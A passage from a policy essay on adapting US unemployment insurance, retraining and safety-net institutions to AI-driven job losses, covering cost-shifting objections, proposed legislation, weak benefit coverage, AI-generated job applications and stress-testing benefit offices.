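Additional spending in a neglected field won't necessarily do much good, as the 44 subscribers in Pennsylvania suggest. The argument about timing could also be wrong. Wyden's bill would give states until January 2028 to change their regular benefits, and AI agents that can do a full day's office work may spread through call centres before then.

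Another objection is that adaptation moves costs from the people who cause harm to the people who bear it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* acknowledges that talk of resilience can pass responsibility to others, who must then "adjust", and reports that Microsoft's own guidance leaves much of the work of safe deployment to its customers. Public support can also weaken the incentive to avoid harm. American states generally charge an employer a higher unemployment tax when more of its former workers claim benefits. If federal taxpayers cover all the extended benefits, that part of the cost no longer depends on who dismissed whom. (The tax has never charged employers for beginners they didn't hire.)

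Who receives help and who pays for it are separate decisions, though. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would fund training and a stronger safety net with a tax on large technology companies. Jason Goldman, a former White House official quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), says this means "the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". The tax addresses the objection fairly well for financial losses, but not for losses that money can't replace, such as two years in which a young person learned no trade.

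The institutions people would rely on may themselves be weak. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) writes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that American workers face AI with union membership at a historic low and an especially stingy safety net. In Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia, fewer than 13% of unemployed workers received benefits in 2023, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. Doubling the length of benefits would not help workers who receive none. Hertel-Fernandez proposes that unions run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining. This might strengthen both unions and the safety net, but unions would need staff and money before they could start.

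The safety net may also become harder to use. In November 2026 the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* proposed that claimants generally complete at least five job-search activities a week. An AI assistant can send five applications in minutes. If a million claimants used one to meet the requirement, employers would receive five million applications a week, many from people with little interest in the job, and meeting the requirement would be weaker evidence that a claimant was really looking for work.

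AI could also weaken the institutions in other ways. Governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so large job losses would reduce it just as more people claimed benefits. The local newspaper that would have reported on a failing benefits office may have closed. These examples are a modest, practical version of the worry behind gradual disempowerment, that several protections can weaken together because each depends on the others.

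Governments can look for such weaknesses before they cause harm. In the spring of 2020, new claims for unemployment benefits in the United States rose from about 200,000 a week to more than 6 million, and many state systems broke down. Bank regulators already test whether banks could survive a hypothetical recession. A state could test its benefits office in a similar way by sending it test claims at ten times the usual volume for a week, some of them written by AI, and counting how many valid claims it would have paid on time.
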